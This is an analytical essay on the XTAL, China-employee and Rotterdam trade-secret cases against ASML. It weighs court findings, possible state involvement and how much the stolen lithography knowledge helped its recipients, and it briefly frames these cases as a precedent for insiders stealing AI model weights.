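# The ASML trade-secret thefts as a precedent for espionage against AI

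## The XTAL theft and the California judgment

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large AI models, depend on these machines. People have used the access their jobs gave them to take ASML's secrets at least three times. In 2015 engineers in California copied software for a start-up called XTAL. In 2023 ASML disclosed that an employee in China had taken data, and in 2025 a Dutch court punished someone for leaking secrets to Russia. Employees of AI companies could copy secrets in much the same way, including model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. How far the ASML thefts can serve as a precedent depends on what the thieves took, who backed them, and how much the recipients benefited.

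The XTAL case came first. It went to a jury trial in open court, so much of the evidence is public. Bloomberg reviewed the trial transcripts for a 2022 investigation, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosts on its website.

### Lithography and the software that corrects it

A lithography machine shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of a chip, and projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Chipmakers repeat this for each layer. ASML held more than 90% of the $17.1 billion market for lithography equipment in 2021, according to Gartner figures in the account that CSET hosts. A machine can be as big as a small house and cost about $170 million.

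The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In one exposure, the smallest distance from the middle of a line to the middle of the gap beside it is roughly k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Their best lenses have an NA of 1.35, so the limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells commercially, use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines.

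Near the resolution limit, the image on the wafer no longer matches the pattern on the mask. Corners come out round, lines end too early, and neighbouring shapes distort each other. Chipmakers compensate by altering the mask pattern, using optical proximity correction (OPC) software to calculate the changes. The software simulates the optics and the chemistry of the coating, predicts the shape that a given mask will print, compares it with the intended circuit, and shifts the edges of the mask pattern to reduce the error. It repeats these steps until the predicted shape is close enough to the intended one. A modern chip has billions of such shapes, and the predictions are only useful if the models behind them match what happens on real wafers. Getting them to match takes years of measuring and tuning.

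Yu Cao, the ASML executive who had run the division that develops this software, told the jury that without OPC "the pattern on the chip is totally scummed" and the chip does not work. The software brought in less than 1% of ASML's revenue, and the company's Board of Management cited that figure in a statement of 17 April 2019 rejecting press suggestions that the theft had involved its core technology (ASML 2019). The board was partly right, since the engineers took no designs for the machines themselves. But revenue is a poor measure of the software's technical importance, because no advanced chip can be made without it.

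Accounts of the case use several names for the software. Witnesses at trial called it OPC, the board called it "Process Window Enhancement" (the process window is the range of focus and exposure within which a pattern still prints correctly), and The Register's *Dutch chip-making specialist ASML rifles through pockets of rival XTAL* (2019) calls it Tachyon SMO, a product name. All three names refer to work by Brion, a Californian software firm that ASML bought in 2007. Van Gerven writes in *Chinese company that stole IP from ASML raises $140M* that Brion had developed the stolen software before the purchase.

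### Two companies, one founder

Zongchang Yu, an engineer educated in China who had worked mostly in Japan and the United States, left ASML in 2012. In January 2014 Yu incorporated XTAL in an office park near San Jose's airport, and a month later founded a second company, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron, in a government-funded industrial zone in Beijing. ASML's lawyers argued at trial that the two companies were essentially one business. There was a separate dispute over whether the Chinese government was involved.

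Yu then hired engineers from ASML's OPC division. According to the trial testimony, they told their managers when they left that they would work on something unrelated. ASML began to doubt this after August 2015, when Song Lan, a director of engineering, resigned and the company examined the computer Lan had used. Investigators found that Lan had been working for both companies at once and had downloaded ASML files, including source code for the OPC software, to a hard drive. Lan took the drive to a new job as XTAL's vice president of engineering. ASML reported similar findings about others who had left for XTAL. Citing press reports, Clarke says in *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case* that six former employees passed information to XTAL.

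Wanyu Li, who became XTAL's IT director, committed the largest single theft. ASML's forensic experts testified that Li had downloaded all 2 million lines of the OPC software's source code to a hard drive. Li then uploaded part of it to a GitHub server, a shared store for code, where about 30 engineers at XTAL and Dongfang could access it. The upload matters more than the size of the download because it gave engineers in both Beijing and San Jose access to stolen code.

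The stolen material included confidential technical manuals as well as source code. Yu had copies of the manuals and emailed them to staff. Het Financieele Dagblad, the Dutch newspaper that brought the case to wide attention in April 2019, reported that pricing strategies were taken too, according to DutchNews' summary, *Chinese spies steal secrets from Dutch chip maker ASML* (2019).

### The Samsung contract

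In January 2016, two years after its founding, XTAL won a $27 million contract to supply OPC software to Samsung Electronics, the South Korean chipmaker and a longtime ASML customer. NL Times' *Not China, but Samsung behind espionage at ASML, CEO suggests* (2019), drawing on the Dutch broadcaster NOS, reports that Samsung also took 30% of XTAL's shares that year. ASML sued XTAL in 2016, after XTAL began marketing its software.

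How much Samsung knew is a separate question from how much it gained. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in an interview that XTAL used the stolen products to serve ASML's largest Korean customer. NOS took the interview to mean that the customer had encouraged the thieves, which went further than what Wennink had said. The next day ASML rejected reports that Samsung had acted maliciously and said a few former employees had initiated the theft. Samsung also denied malicious involvement. As far as the published accounts show, nothing that came out at trial contradicts either company on this point. But ASML had an obvious interest in staying on good terms with one of its biggest customers, so its statement should carry less weight than a court finding.

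ASML has also been inconsistent about whether it lost any business to XTAL. The board wrote in April 2019 that ASML had "thwarted" XTAL's deal with the Korean customer and had lost nothing by it. NL Times reports that ASML lost Samsung as a customer for this software. In May 2019, in its release on the final judgment, ASML (2019) referred to customers that XTAL had "initially lured away, or tried to lure away". Most likely, some OPC work moved to XTAL for a time and the lawsuit stopped it before the sums became large.

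### One bad employee or a company's plan?

At trial, XTAL's attorney, Donald Putterman, did not dispute that Li had stolen the source code. "It was wrong. It was illegal. Off the charts," Putterman told the court. But Putterman argued that Li had acted alone, that nobody else at XTAL knew Li had the code, and that the company had never used it or "made a penny on it". Lan said that a backup of the ASML mailbox, made to keep some personal data, had accidentally included the other copy in an email attachment, which Lan had never opened. If all of this were true, the $27 million contract would have paid for software that XTAL's engineers had written themselves.

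ASML's forensic evidence weakened the defence's case on who knew about the code. It sat on a server open to some 30 colleagues, so one man could hardly have kept it secret. The experts also found emails, with Yu among the recipients, in which employees discussed using ASML's source code to speed up XTAL's own development. Yu testified to seeing no problem at the time in using some internal ASML material as guidance, and had called it "very good reference for our modeling work" in an email. This last piece of evidence is perhaps the most instructive, because an engineer who reads a competitor's manual to learn which approach works has used the trade secret, even if they never copy any code and none appears in the finished product.

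Bloomberg's account gives less evidence that XTAL built the stolen code into its product. The access, emails and manuals show that XTAL had the stolen material and that its leaders knew, but they do not show line by line what went into the software that Samsung bought. ASML later said it had proved that XTAL's intellectual property was "contaminated" with its secrets. The court had made XTAL hand over computers, source code and other devices for inspection, as Grimes (2018) notes in *California Jury Awards More Than $223 Million in Trade Secret Theft Case*. The full extent of the copying will probably never be known, because Lan erased as much as 61 gigabytes from a hard drive after ASML announced that it would sue, and Li broke another drive's circuit board into pieces before giving the drive to XTAL's lawyers on the eve of the trial.

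### The verdict of November 2018

On 28 November 2018 the jury found against XTAL on all five counts, which covered stealing trade secrets, inducing ASML's employees to break their contracts, helping them breach their duty of loyalty, and violating California's computer fraud law. The jury also found that XTAL had acted with malice, which later multiplied the amount XTAL owed.

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so ASML also had to prove that it had taken such steps. The jury agreed that ASML had "made reasonable efforts under the circumstances to keep those items secret". This legal standard evidently requires only modest security, since a company can meet it and still have an employee leave with an entire program.

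The jury awarded ASML $223 million, plus $1.2 million under the computer fraud law for the cost of investigating the theft. Under California law, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the owner of a trade secret can recover both its actual loss and any "unjust enrichment", the other side's gain from the theft, as long as the same money is not counted twice. One accepted measure of that gain, according to Business Law Today's *Understanding IP Damages, Part 4*, is the development costs that the thief saved. ASML's lawyers used this measure. The board wrote in its April statement that there was no "sustained actual damage to speak of" and that the award rested mainly on research and development that XTAL had not had to pay for.

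Six days before that statement, however, ASML (2019) had described the same $223 million as unjust enrichment "in connection with lost sales opportunities". The company dropped this wording in both of its later statements, and in its release on the final judgment it again named saved research costs as the main element. The later version is more plausible, because losing the entire Samsung contract would account for only $27 million of the $223 million.

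Saved costs do not fully explain the $223 million either. The jury put XTAL's gain at more than twice the $100 million that ASML told the court it had spent on the technology over ten years. ASML's statements do not explain the difference, but the jury may have counted the value of reaching the market years early, or what a newcomer without Brion's experience would have had to spend. Either way, the figure is a jury's estimate of a hypothetical cost, so it is an uncertain measure of what the stolen knowledge was worth in practice.

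The sums also explain why hardly anyone had heard of the case before April 2019. *ASML Wins $845 Million Trade-Theft Case Against Bankrupt XTAL* (Proper, 2019) recounts that shareholders at ASML's annual meeting that month asked Wennink why the company had not disclosed it earlier. The board answered that the business was small, the loss close to nil and the award uncollectable, so the matter was not material to investors. ASML had asked a jury for a very large sum but told its shareholders that little had happened. The two positions are compatible, since the first concerns XTAL's gain and the second ASML's loss, but ASML had reason to stress the gain to the jury and the small loss to shareholders.

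### From $223 million to $845 million

On 3 May 2019 the Santa Clara County Superior Court entered a final judgment of $845 million, which The Register counted among the largest trade-secret judgments in American history. The judge did not revise the jury's estimate of XTAL's gain, and most of the increase over that figure was punitive.

If a theft is "willful and malicious", California law allows a court to add exemplary damages of up to twice the original award. The commentary in Justia's *CACI No. 4411. Punitive Damages for Willful and Malicious Misappropriation*, a state model jury instruction, suggests that the jury decides whether there was malice and the judge then sets the amount, which would explain the two stages. The judge may also order the loser to pay the winner's attorney and expert witness fees under *Civil Code section 3426.4*, reproduced on Public.Law.

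Neither ASML nor *Court Finally Awards ASML $845 Million in Damages and an Injunction* (Grimes, 2019) itemises the total, but the statute allows a rough reconstruction. The trade-secret provision would permit at most the original $223 million award plus twice that amount, or $669 million before fees. The remaining $176 million or so may include fees, interest and investigation costs, as well as punitive damages on the other four counts, since ASML wrote that the finding of malice entitled it to punitive damages on all five. How the remainder divides among these is guesswork. The headline figure of $845 million is fairly clearly a poor guide to the value of the software, and the $223 million is a better one, with the reservations above.

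### What ASML got out of the bankruptcy

XTAL could pay neither sum. It filed for bankruptcy on 17 December 2018, less than three weeks after the verdict, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Court Awards $854m to Dutch Chip Maker ASML*. The magazine wrongly calls XTAL a maker of virtual-reality headsets. A U.S. bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against the debtor, and XTAL filed before the trial court had entered judgment. ASML therefore had to ask the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California (2019) to let the trial finish and to return the case to the state court.

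XTAL wanted to auction its patents and software "free and clear" of other parties' claims. A buyer could then have acquired ASML's secrets inside a lawfully purchased product. ASML objected, and its objection came before the Bankruptcy Court at a hearing in February 2019. ASML also opposed XTAL's request to wind up or abandon a Chinese subsidiary. The bankruptcy judge sent the case back to the state court, and the two companies settled. The Bankruptcy Court was due to hear the motion to approve their settlement on 2 May, the day before the final judgment. The US Trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies, had objected to it, as had the law firm Putterman Landry + Yu, which had its own claim against XTAL.

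Under the settlement, ASML was to receive "most, if not all" of XTAL's intellectual property. ASML also obtained an injunction that barred XTAL from developing the software ASML considered contaminated, kept XTAL out of Brion's line of business for a period, and allowed ASML to tell XTAL's customers about the verdict. ASML thus regained control of the copy in San Jose and removed a competitor from the market, which was probably worth more to it than any money it could have collected.

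The injunction, as ASML describes it, is addressed only to XTAL. Engineers at Dongfang, a separate company in another country, had been able to access the shared server. XTAL asked the Bankruptcy Court to approve a separate settlement with the "DFJY Parties", apparently Dongfang Jingyuan and those connected with it, but the court's calendar doesn't give the terms. In its February 2022 annual report, ASML warned that Dongfang was marketing products in China that could infringe ASML's rights (Taipei Times, 2022).

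ASML wrote that the settlement closed all proceedings between the parties, and listed those in a trial court, an appellate court, the bankruptcy court and arbitrations. It mentioned no case in the Netherlands.

### The criminal cases

ASML's lawyers referred the matter to the district attorney of Santa Clara County, who charged Yu, Li and Lan with theft of trade secrets in April 2019. Li pleaded guilty to a felony and received seven months of electronic monitoring. Lan pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received 90 days of community service. According to the prosecutor, Erin West, both pleas were for taking computer data, which is a narrower admission than theft of trade secrets. The finding that the men's employer stole trade secrets therefore rests on the civil verdict, and a civil jury generally has to find only that a claim is more likely true than not.

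Yu, whom ASML's attorneys accused of organising the thefts, never faced the criminal charge in court. When officers went to arrest the three in May 2019, Yu had already left for China. The warrant was still outstanding in 2022, and by then Yu was running Dongfang in Beijing.

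## Whether governments were behind the thefts

People suspect the Chinese government of a part in the XTAL theft mainly because of Yu's success in Beijing. ASML's trial lawyers argued that the theft served a state plan. US security officials describe a looser arrangement, in which the government encourages and rewards people who bring it foreign technology. ASML's management, however, has said that a few employees stole to get rich.

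### Plan, reward or greed

"It is a plot to get technology for the Chinese government," Patrick Ryan, ASML's lead attorney, told the court in 2018. He alleged that Yu had created XTAL and Dongfang at the direction of Jingyuan Han, who heads China Oriental Group, a large steel producer. Han's company biography lists several Communist Party roles. Anna Puglisi, a senior fellow at CSET, discusses such cases more generally in the Bloomberg article that CSET hosts. Puglisi grants that they can look anecdotal individually, but argues that comparing them shows the government's involvement.

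The same article describes what national security authorities call China's playbook: inducements from Beijing, theft by well-placed workers, and victims who keep quiet to protect their access to the Chinese market. On this view, a programme that pays whoever delivers a scarce technology is enough to bring about a theft, even if no official orders it or knows about it beforehand.

Het Financieele Dagblad tied the theft to China on 11 April 2019. The same day, Wennink, ASML's chief executive, said the company had been "robbed by a handful of our own employees" in Silicon Valley, who broke the law "to enrich themselves". ASML added that the thieves had various nationalities and that XTAL's funding came from South Korea as well as China.

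These accounts overlap more than the quotations suggest, because an engineer can steal purely for money and a state can still have offered that money. Wennink denied "a national conspiracy", and someone who believes in the playbook could agree. Ryan's detailed argument was also largely about incentives. Ryan said the goal was to tap into Chinese support programmes while delivering technology for the country's semiconductor initiative. The accounts do disagree about whether anyone acting for the state gave Yu instructions, and on that point Ryan's case depended on Han.

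### What ASML said in court and in public

Even so, ASML's lawyers and its management made statements that are hard to reconcile. Another of its attorneys, Andrew Winetroub, told the court that the conduct was "consistent with a broader strategy" of the Chinese government, and that ASML had evidence of government money going to Dongfang. Months later the company dismissed talk of a government-directed conspiracy as "wide speculation". ASML declined to comment when Bloomberg compared the two positions in 2022.

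ASML's lawyers and its management each had reasons to say what they did. Alleging a plot that reached Beijing helped the lawyers because it made it harder for XTAL to blame everything on Li, and a jury that believed the allegation would probably find malice more easily. Management had a market to protect. Bloomberg wrote that under Wennink China had gone from "a rounding error" to ASML's third-biggest market, and Wennink himself made the connection in his denial, saying that ASML resented any suggestion that the theft should affect its business in China. ASML also opposed the Dutch government's refusal, since 2019, to let it sell its most advanced machines there. Blaming the Chinese state for the theft would have helped those who wanted tighter limits.

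Bits&Chips' *Chinese government implicated in tech theft at ASML* noted this awkward position at the time. Nick Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told Bloomberg that many companies go to extraordinary lengths to hide such thefts from the public and their investors. Wennink's denial therefore deserves less weight than it would if ASML had nothing to lose in China. The lawyers' claims also deserve less weight, because an attorney's argument is not evidence.

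China's foreign ministry called the allegations "malicious hype" by anti-China politicians in the United States and said that China "didn't make its technology achievements by stealing or robbing from others". The reply quoted by Bloomberg is about China in general and does not explain the public support for Dongfang.

### What the Chinese state gave Dongfang

That support began early. In 2014, the year Yu founded both companies, China launched a $150 billion semiconductor initiative. In 2015, the year of the thefts, Dongfang agreed to do research with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics, a state semiconductor centre. The institute's director, Tianchun Ye, was also the chief scientist in charge of China's chip-equipment development, and Dongfang and the institute later formed a joint venture. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), Het Financieele Dagblad found that Dongfang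 had ties to the Ministry of Science and Technology and had received subsidies for a project to strengthen China's position in chip machinery.

The favours continued after the California jury found against XTAL. In 2019 the Chinese authorities granted Dongfang a wide-ranging patent that includes OPC software. That year Yu watched the military parade for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic from the invitation-only reviewing stand. In May 2021 Dongfang received the title of "little giant", which the Taipei Times says is given to start-ups in a programme to build a tech industry that can rival Silicon Valley. A 2020 book quotes Yu as saying he hoped to help China make its own OPC software and "break the foreign monopoly".

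The 2015 agreement shows that a state institute was working with Dongfang while engineers were copying ASML's files, but not that the institute knew about the copying. The later honours are stronger evidence, because the verdict was public by then and anyone who checked Yu's record could have found it. At the least, the Chinese state kept rewarding Yu after a jury had found that his American company stole with malice. One innocent explanation for part of this is that China badly wanted a domestic supplier of OPC software and had few to choose from. The "little giant" title also has thousands of holders.

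It is unclear whether the Chinese government directed the thefts. China Oriental owned more than half of Dongfang through subsidiaries until 2019, according to Datenna, a Dutch firm that tracks the ownership of Chinese companies, so Han was well placed to give Yu orders. But Han was a steel magnate, and even though he held party posts, his control wouldn't show that the government was directing Dongfang. Wealthy investors buy into favoured industries for their own reasons. The Samsung contract also fits a start-up seeking revenue better than a state project meant to serve China, though Dongfang's engineers had access to stolen code as well.

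On this evidence, the Chinese state funded and rewarded Dongfang, and its programmes gave people like Yu a strong incentive to obtain foreign technology. Nobody has publicly shown that the state directed the theft.

### Why the California court left the question open

ASML wanted to show the jury its evidence about the Chinese government. XTAL's attorney, Putterman, objected to what he called repeated efforts to introduce prejudice about China indirectly, and the judge told ASML to keep to its allegations against XTAL. The jury therefore never weighed the government's role, which it didn't need to consider to decide the five counts. Its verdict doesn't show whether the Chinese government was behind the thefts, as Ryan alleged.

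Under US federal law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agent, whereas ordinary trade-secret theft requires no foreign beneficiary. Federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with economic espionage, and a jury convicted him in 2026. Yu, Li and Lan faced charges under California law instead.

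Even a conviction for economic espionage would not have settled whether a government was behind the thefts, because the offence requires only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Someone who steals a program in the hope of a state grant may be guilty even if no official asked for anything. The offence does not distinguish between a government that orders a theft and one that merely pays for the results.

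### The employee in China

It is much harder to judge whether a government was behind the next known theft. In its annual report of February 2023, ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its proprietary technology from an internal system that stores product information. ASML did not consider the theft material to its business, but warned that it might have breached export controls, which are government limits on sending listed goods, software or technical data abroad.

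In October 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the person had taken company secrets and gone to work for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), credits the Huawei link to ASML in one passage and cites NRC for it in another. NRC is the better attribution, since ASML's February disclosure had not named a new employer.

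ASML has not said publicly which files the employee took or whether any concerned EUV machines. The Dutch government does not allow EUV sales in China, so ASML's staff there service DUV equipment, and the files are more likely to concern DUV. This is a guess, because a central product-data system may hold far more data than one employee needs. It is also unclear whether Huawei asked for the data, received it or knew about it.

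The job at Huawei fits all three views. An engineer might have taken files to impress a new employer, a recruiter might have hinted that they would be welcome, or an official might have asked for them. Because Huawei is important to China's chip industry, the state could plausibly have benefited from the data, but that doesn't show who wanted it taken. A breach of export controls would not show this either, because the rules cover the transfer of the data whatever the motive.

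### The Rotterdam conviction

In the third case, which involved Russia, an intelligence service did report a link to a foreign agency. On 10 July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison. Dutch courts do not publish defendants' names, but *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (Vifflin, 2025) identifies him as German Aksenov. He had worked for ASML and for NXP, a Dutch chipmaker.

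Between January 2023 and August 2024, Aksenov shared files on chip manufacturing through Google Drive and Telegram, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025), a law firm's summary of the judgment. The files were largely about how to set up production lines. Aksenov denied being a spy and said he had kept ASML's files for his own use, though he conceded, "Yes, I gave advice." The court did not believe he had needed the files for his work. It found that he had entered his employers' systems specifically to help his Russian contact, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*, which draws on the court's notice.

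The AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service, stated in an official report that Aksenov had been in touch with a Russian who worked for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The court heard about the report at a pre-trial hearing, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML worker arrested last year had links to Russian agency AVR* (2025). Prosecutors said that Aksenov had supplied his data to someone at Russia's Innovative Engineering Center. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, they claimed that the centre runs projects to steal foreign companies' information and has the arms maker Rostec as a client, and that the data helped to set up a chip factory in Russia. Prosecutors also alleged that Aksenov had handed over USB sticks in Moscow to contacts of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

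The court's findings were much narrower. It found that Aksenov had helped "a person in Russia", but acquitted him of taking files there on USB sticks. Because it could not establish that anyone had paid him, it sentenced him to three years instead of the four that prosecutors wanted. Press accounts of the verdict mention no finding by the court about the SVR, the FSB or the engineering centre. Aksenov had 14 days to appeal, and the press does not appear to have reported an appeal.

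The judges could convict without deciding whom the recipient worked for, because EU sanctions dating from 2014 prohibit this kind of technical assistance to people in Russia whether or not they work for the state. In *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (WorldECR, 2025), the Dutch lawyer Yvo Amar said this was the first Dutch case he knew of on the digital export of technical assistance. He thought prosecutors could have relied on export controls instead and had probably chosen sanctions for technical reasons.

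Other Dutch offences covered only some spying. According to a document from the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, prosecutors can charge an employee with bribery if someone rewards the employee for spying, but not if the employee helps a foreign power out of conviction or loyalty. They can also charge any computer crimes or theft the spy committed. Under such laws, a court can punish someone for leaking to a foreign state without deciding what role the state played.

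Before the trial had ended, the responsible Dutch minister barred Aksenov from the Netherlands for 20 years as a danger to national security. The ban shows that the government took the AIVD's report seriously, though a minister needs less proof for an entry ban than a court needs for a conviction. The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years over tech espionage* adds that Aksenov had earlier worked for Mapper, a bankrupt lithography firm that ASML took over. Mapper's former Russian subsidiary now belongs to a company that makes drones. This gives investigators a lead, but nobody has shown that his files reached that company.

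A press profile copied on the forum SemiWiki asked whether Aksenov was a master spy or a failed "operator". It noted that his hard drives also held documents from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which is consistent with hoarding as well as spying. Greed has the least support of the three explanations for Aksenov, since the court found no payment. The AIVD's report makes it fairly likely that the Russian state was involved in some way. It is still unknown whether the SVR told him what to take or took an interest in him when he was already sharing files.

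### The case for a systemic threat

Girardi and Horan would probably consider much of this sorting irrelevant. In a study published in July 2026 with funding from the Dutch foreign ministry, they conclude that Chinese interference in Dutch industry is "a systemic, long-term threat rather than a collection of isolated incidents". They use an FBI model to describe a cycle in which the Chinese government brings in foreign knowledge, has civilian and military institutions analyse it, passes it to Chinese companies, and turns it into new products.

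There is good evidence that China targets the chip industry. Girardi and Horan write that a Chinese hacking group they call Chimaera stole chip designs from NXP between 2017 and 2020. Dutch military intelligence has also said that Chinese spies targeted the country's semiconductor, aerospace and maritime industries to strengthen China's armed forces, according to Reuters' *Chinese spies targeted Dutch industries, including chipmaker ASML, to strengthen military*. This background makes a state role in any one theft more likely, but it cannot prove one, because ASML's secrets would attract private thieves too.

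The study adds little on the ASML cases. Its account of XTAL relies on a single press article. It repeats that the thieves acted "for personal gain", then presents the case as an example of Beijing coercing employees to steal. The reason it gives is that the founder now lives and works in Beijing. The published accounts of the trial contain no sign that anyone coerced Yu or the engineers. The study also uses the employee who went to Huawei to illustrate the Thousand Talents Programme, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting experts abroad, but does not say that the programme recruited this employee.

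The larger difficulty is that Girardi and Horan see "little meaningful distinction" between the acts of supposedly private citizens and those of the Chinese government, though their executive summary says only that the distinction becomes blurry. They have a reason for this view, since Chinese intelligence officers often pose as private citizens, and the distinction may not matter much to a company that wants to keep its secrets. But anyone who defines state action this broadly has already assumed that the state was behind XTAL, and no fact about the case could show otherwise.

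### Evidence that would tell the views apart

Evidence that a government directed a theft would have to date from before the theft. In 2020 the AIVD exposed a Russian espionage network in the Dutch high-tech sector, identifying both the sources and two Russian intelligence officers, who had to leave the country. In the XTAL case, comparable evidence would be a message in which an official, or Han acting for one, told Yu to obtain ASML's software. In Aksenov's case, it would be a request from the SVR for particular files.

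With grant records, researchers could test the idea that the state encouraged and rewarded private thieves. The records might show what Dongfang promised in return for public money and when, and whether any official asked how a new company could have OPC software so soon. If officials knew the software was stolen and paid anyway, the funding would amount to encouraging theft. The support for Dongfang would look like ordinary industrial policy if similar companies with no stolen code received just as much.

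The private-gain view depends most on evidence about the thief's personal finances. A thief who offers the same files to several buyers in different countries is probably after money, but one who gives them away for eighteen months probably is not.

Some of this evidence already exists. ASML's lawyers had material on Dongfang's government funding that they could not show the jury. The AIVD presumably knows more about the SVR contact than it told the court in Rotterdam. Yu could explain more about XTAL than anyone else, but he is in Beijing, where the California warrant has no force.

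## How much the stolen knowledge helped its receivers

The thieves' employers and contacts gained more in some technologies than in others. XTAL probably saved years of work on its software. No public evidence shows that stolen files brought anyone much closer to building an EUV machine. China has an EUV prototype that owes much to ASML, but published accounts of it describe former employees and second-hand parts, which raise different legal and practical questions from theft.

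### Two years against ten

ASML's lawyers told the jury that the company had spent ten years and $100 million on its OPC software, and that XTAL had reproduced the technology in two years. According to the account that CSET hosts, Ryan, the lead attorney, said XTAL could work so fast because it "knew which ones were dead ends". That is plausible, because tuning the models behind such software involves many failed attempts, and the finished code and manuals contain only the equations that worked.

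Robert Castellano, who heads the research firm The Information Network, told Bloomberg that mastering OPC could close some of China's gap with ASML, because better corrections would let chipmakers using Chinese machines pack more transistors onto a chip.

The stolen knowledge seems more likely to have saved XTAL a few years than the eight implied by the lawyers' comparison. The corresponding saving of about $80 million, at ASML's average of $10 million a year, is probably too high as well. XTAL's two years run from its incorporation to the Samsung contract, and a customer can sign for unfinished software. There is no public evidence that XTAL's product worked as well as ASML's. XTAL's engineers had also worked on ASML's version, so they would have avoided some dead ends from memory, and the known copying took place in 2015, when XTAL had already existed for a year. Even an honest newcomer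 could have started from years of published research on OPC.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the other two thefts. ASML has not described the files its former employee in China took, and the claim that Aksenov's data helped set up a Russian chip factory comes from prosecutors.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

The best evidence that knowledge from ASML can speed up EUV development comes from Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The machine, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, generated EUV light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The Chinese government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered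 2030 more realistic.

These sources mostly describe hiring. From 2019, China offered semiconductor experts working abroad help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who know the technology but face fewer professional constraints than current staff. One recruit received an identity card with a false name, then met former colleagues who were also using aliases.

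The project also depends on reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works. About 100 recent graduates dismantle and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who successfully reassemble a component earn a bonus. The parts come from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer.

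Reuters documents no theft. Its sources mention no copied files, and it could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against former ASML employees in the programme. The recruits may still have broken the law, since confidentiality clauses bind them after they leave ASML and an engineer can misuse a trade secret from memory. But changing employers is legal, and dismantling a lawfully bought machine is generally legal too. Two sources also said the prototype contains export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. If so, someone may have breached export controls, which is a separate offence from stealing secrets.

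Lin Nan's case shows how hard it can be to distinguish stolen secrets from general skill. Lin once headed ASML's work on light sources and now leads a team at a Shanghai institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. According to 快科技's *ASML的第二道防线被撕开缺口！国产量检测要用EUV了* (2026), a Chinese trade article, Lin also founded a company that works on the tiny tin droplets these sources use to produce light. Lin's years at ASML must have helped, but a court would have to decide whether Lin used ASML's secrets or only general skill. The patents are public, so ASML can read them.

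The sources told Reuters that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the veterans' intimate knowledge. Their account is strong evidence that ASML's knowledge is valuable to a rival, but much weaker evidence that stolen documents are, because the project had people who understood the machines.

### What copying leaves out

In their 2019 article *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, published in *International Security*, the military technology scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that latecomers cannot catch up cheaply by copying. They held that weapons had become so complex that imitation grew harder even as information travelled more easily. One of their cases was China's effort to imitate American stealth fighters.

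*ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and two co-authors, July 2026) accepts that a rival with an EUV machine would learn faster about components and subsystems, and would see some of ASML's design choices. But the rival would still lack the knowledge of how to make the subsystems work together, experience from trial and error, relationships with suppliers, and the ability to keep the machine running. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people and organisations gain by practice and which documents do not capture.

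EUV machines require a great deal of practical know-how because they run thousands of interdependent processes within tolerances often smaller than an atom. A small error in alignment, temperature or vibration can ruin chips. In the light source, for example, a laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a 200,000°C plasma that emits EUV light. This also throws tin debris onto the mirror that collects the light. 钛媒体's *厚度决定速度*, a long Chinese account of the industry published in November 2026, explains that higher power means harder bombardment and a shorter life for the mirror. Engineers therefore have to improve power, cleanliness and durability together, and a drawing of the mirror does little to help them do so.

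ASML does not hold all the necessary knowledge itself. According to 钛媒体, the German companies Trumpf and Zeiss are the only suppliers of the drive laser and the mirrors, respectively. ASML bought Cymer, the American firm that builds the complete light source, in 2013, and owns 24.9% of Zeiss's semiconductor business. Even an employee who copied every file at ASML would miss much of what Trumpf and Zeiss know. Reuters' sources blamed the Shenzhen project's lag largely on the difficulty of obtaining optics like those from Zeiss, which fits this account.

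In an interview in 凤凰网财经's *摩尔定律走到尽头* (2026), Yu, the founder of XTAL and Dongfang, similarly called the EUV machine perhaps the hardest thing people have ever manufactured, and said that persistence alone is often not enough to build such things. Yu has a commercial reason to stress this, because Dongfang sells ways to improve chips without finer lithography. Still, Yu claims to have witnessed ASML's struggles with EUV directly or indirectly, and is among the people least likely to exaggerate the obstacles to copying ASML.

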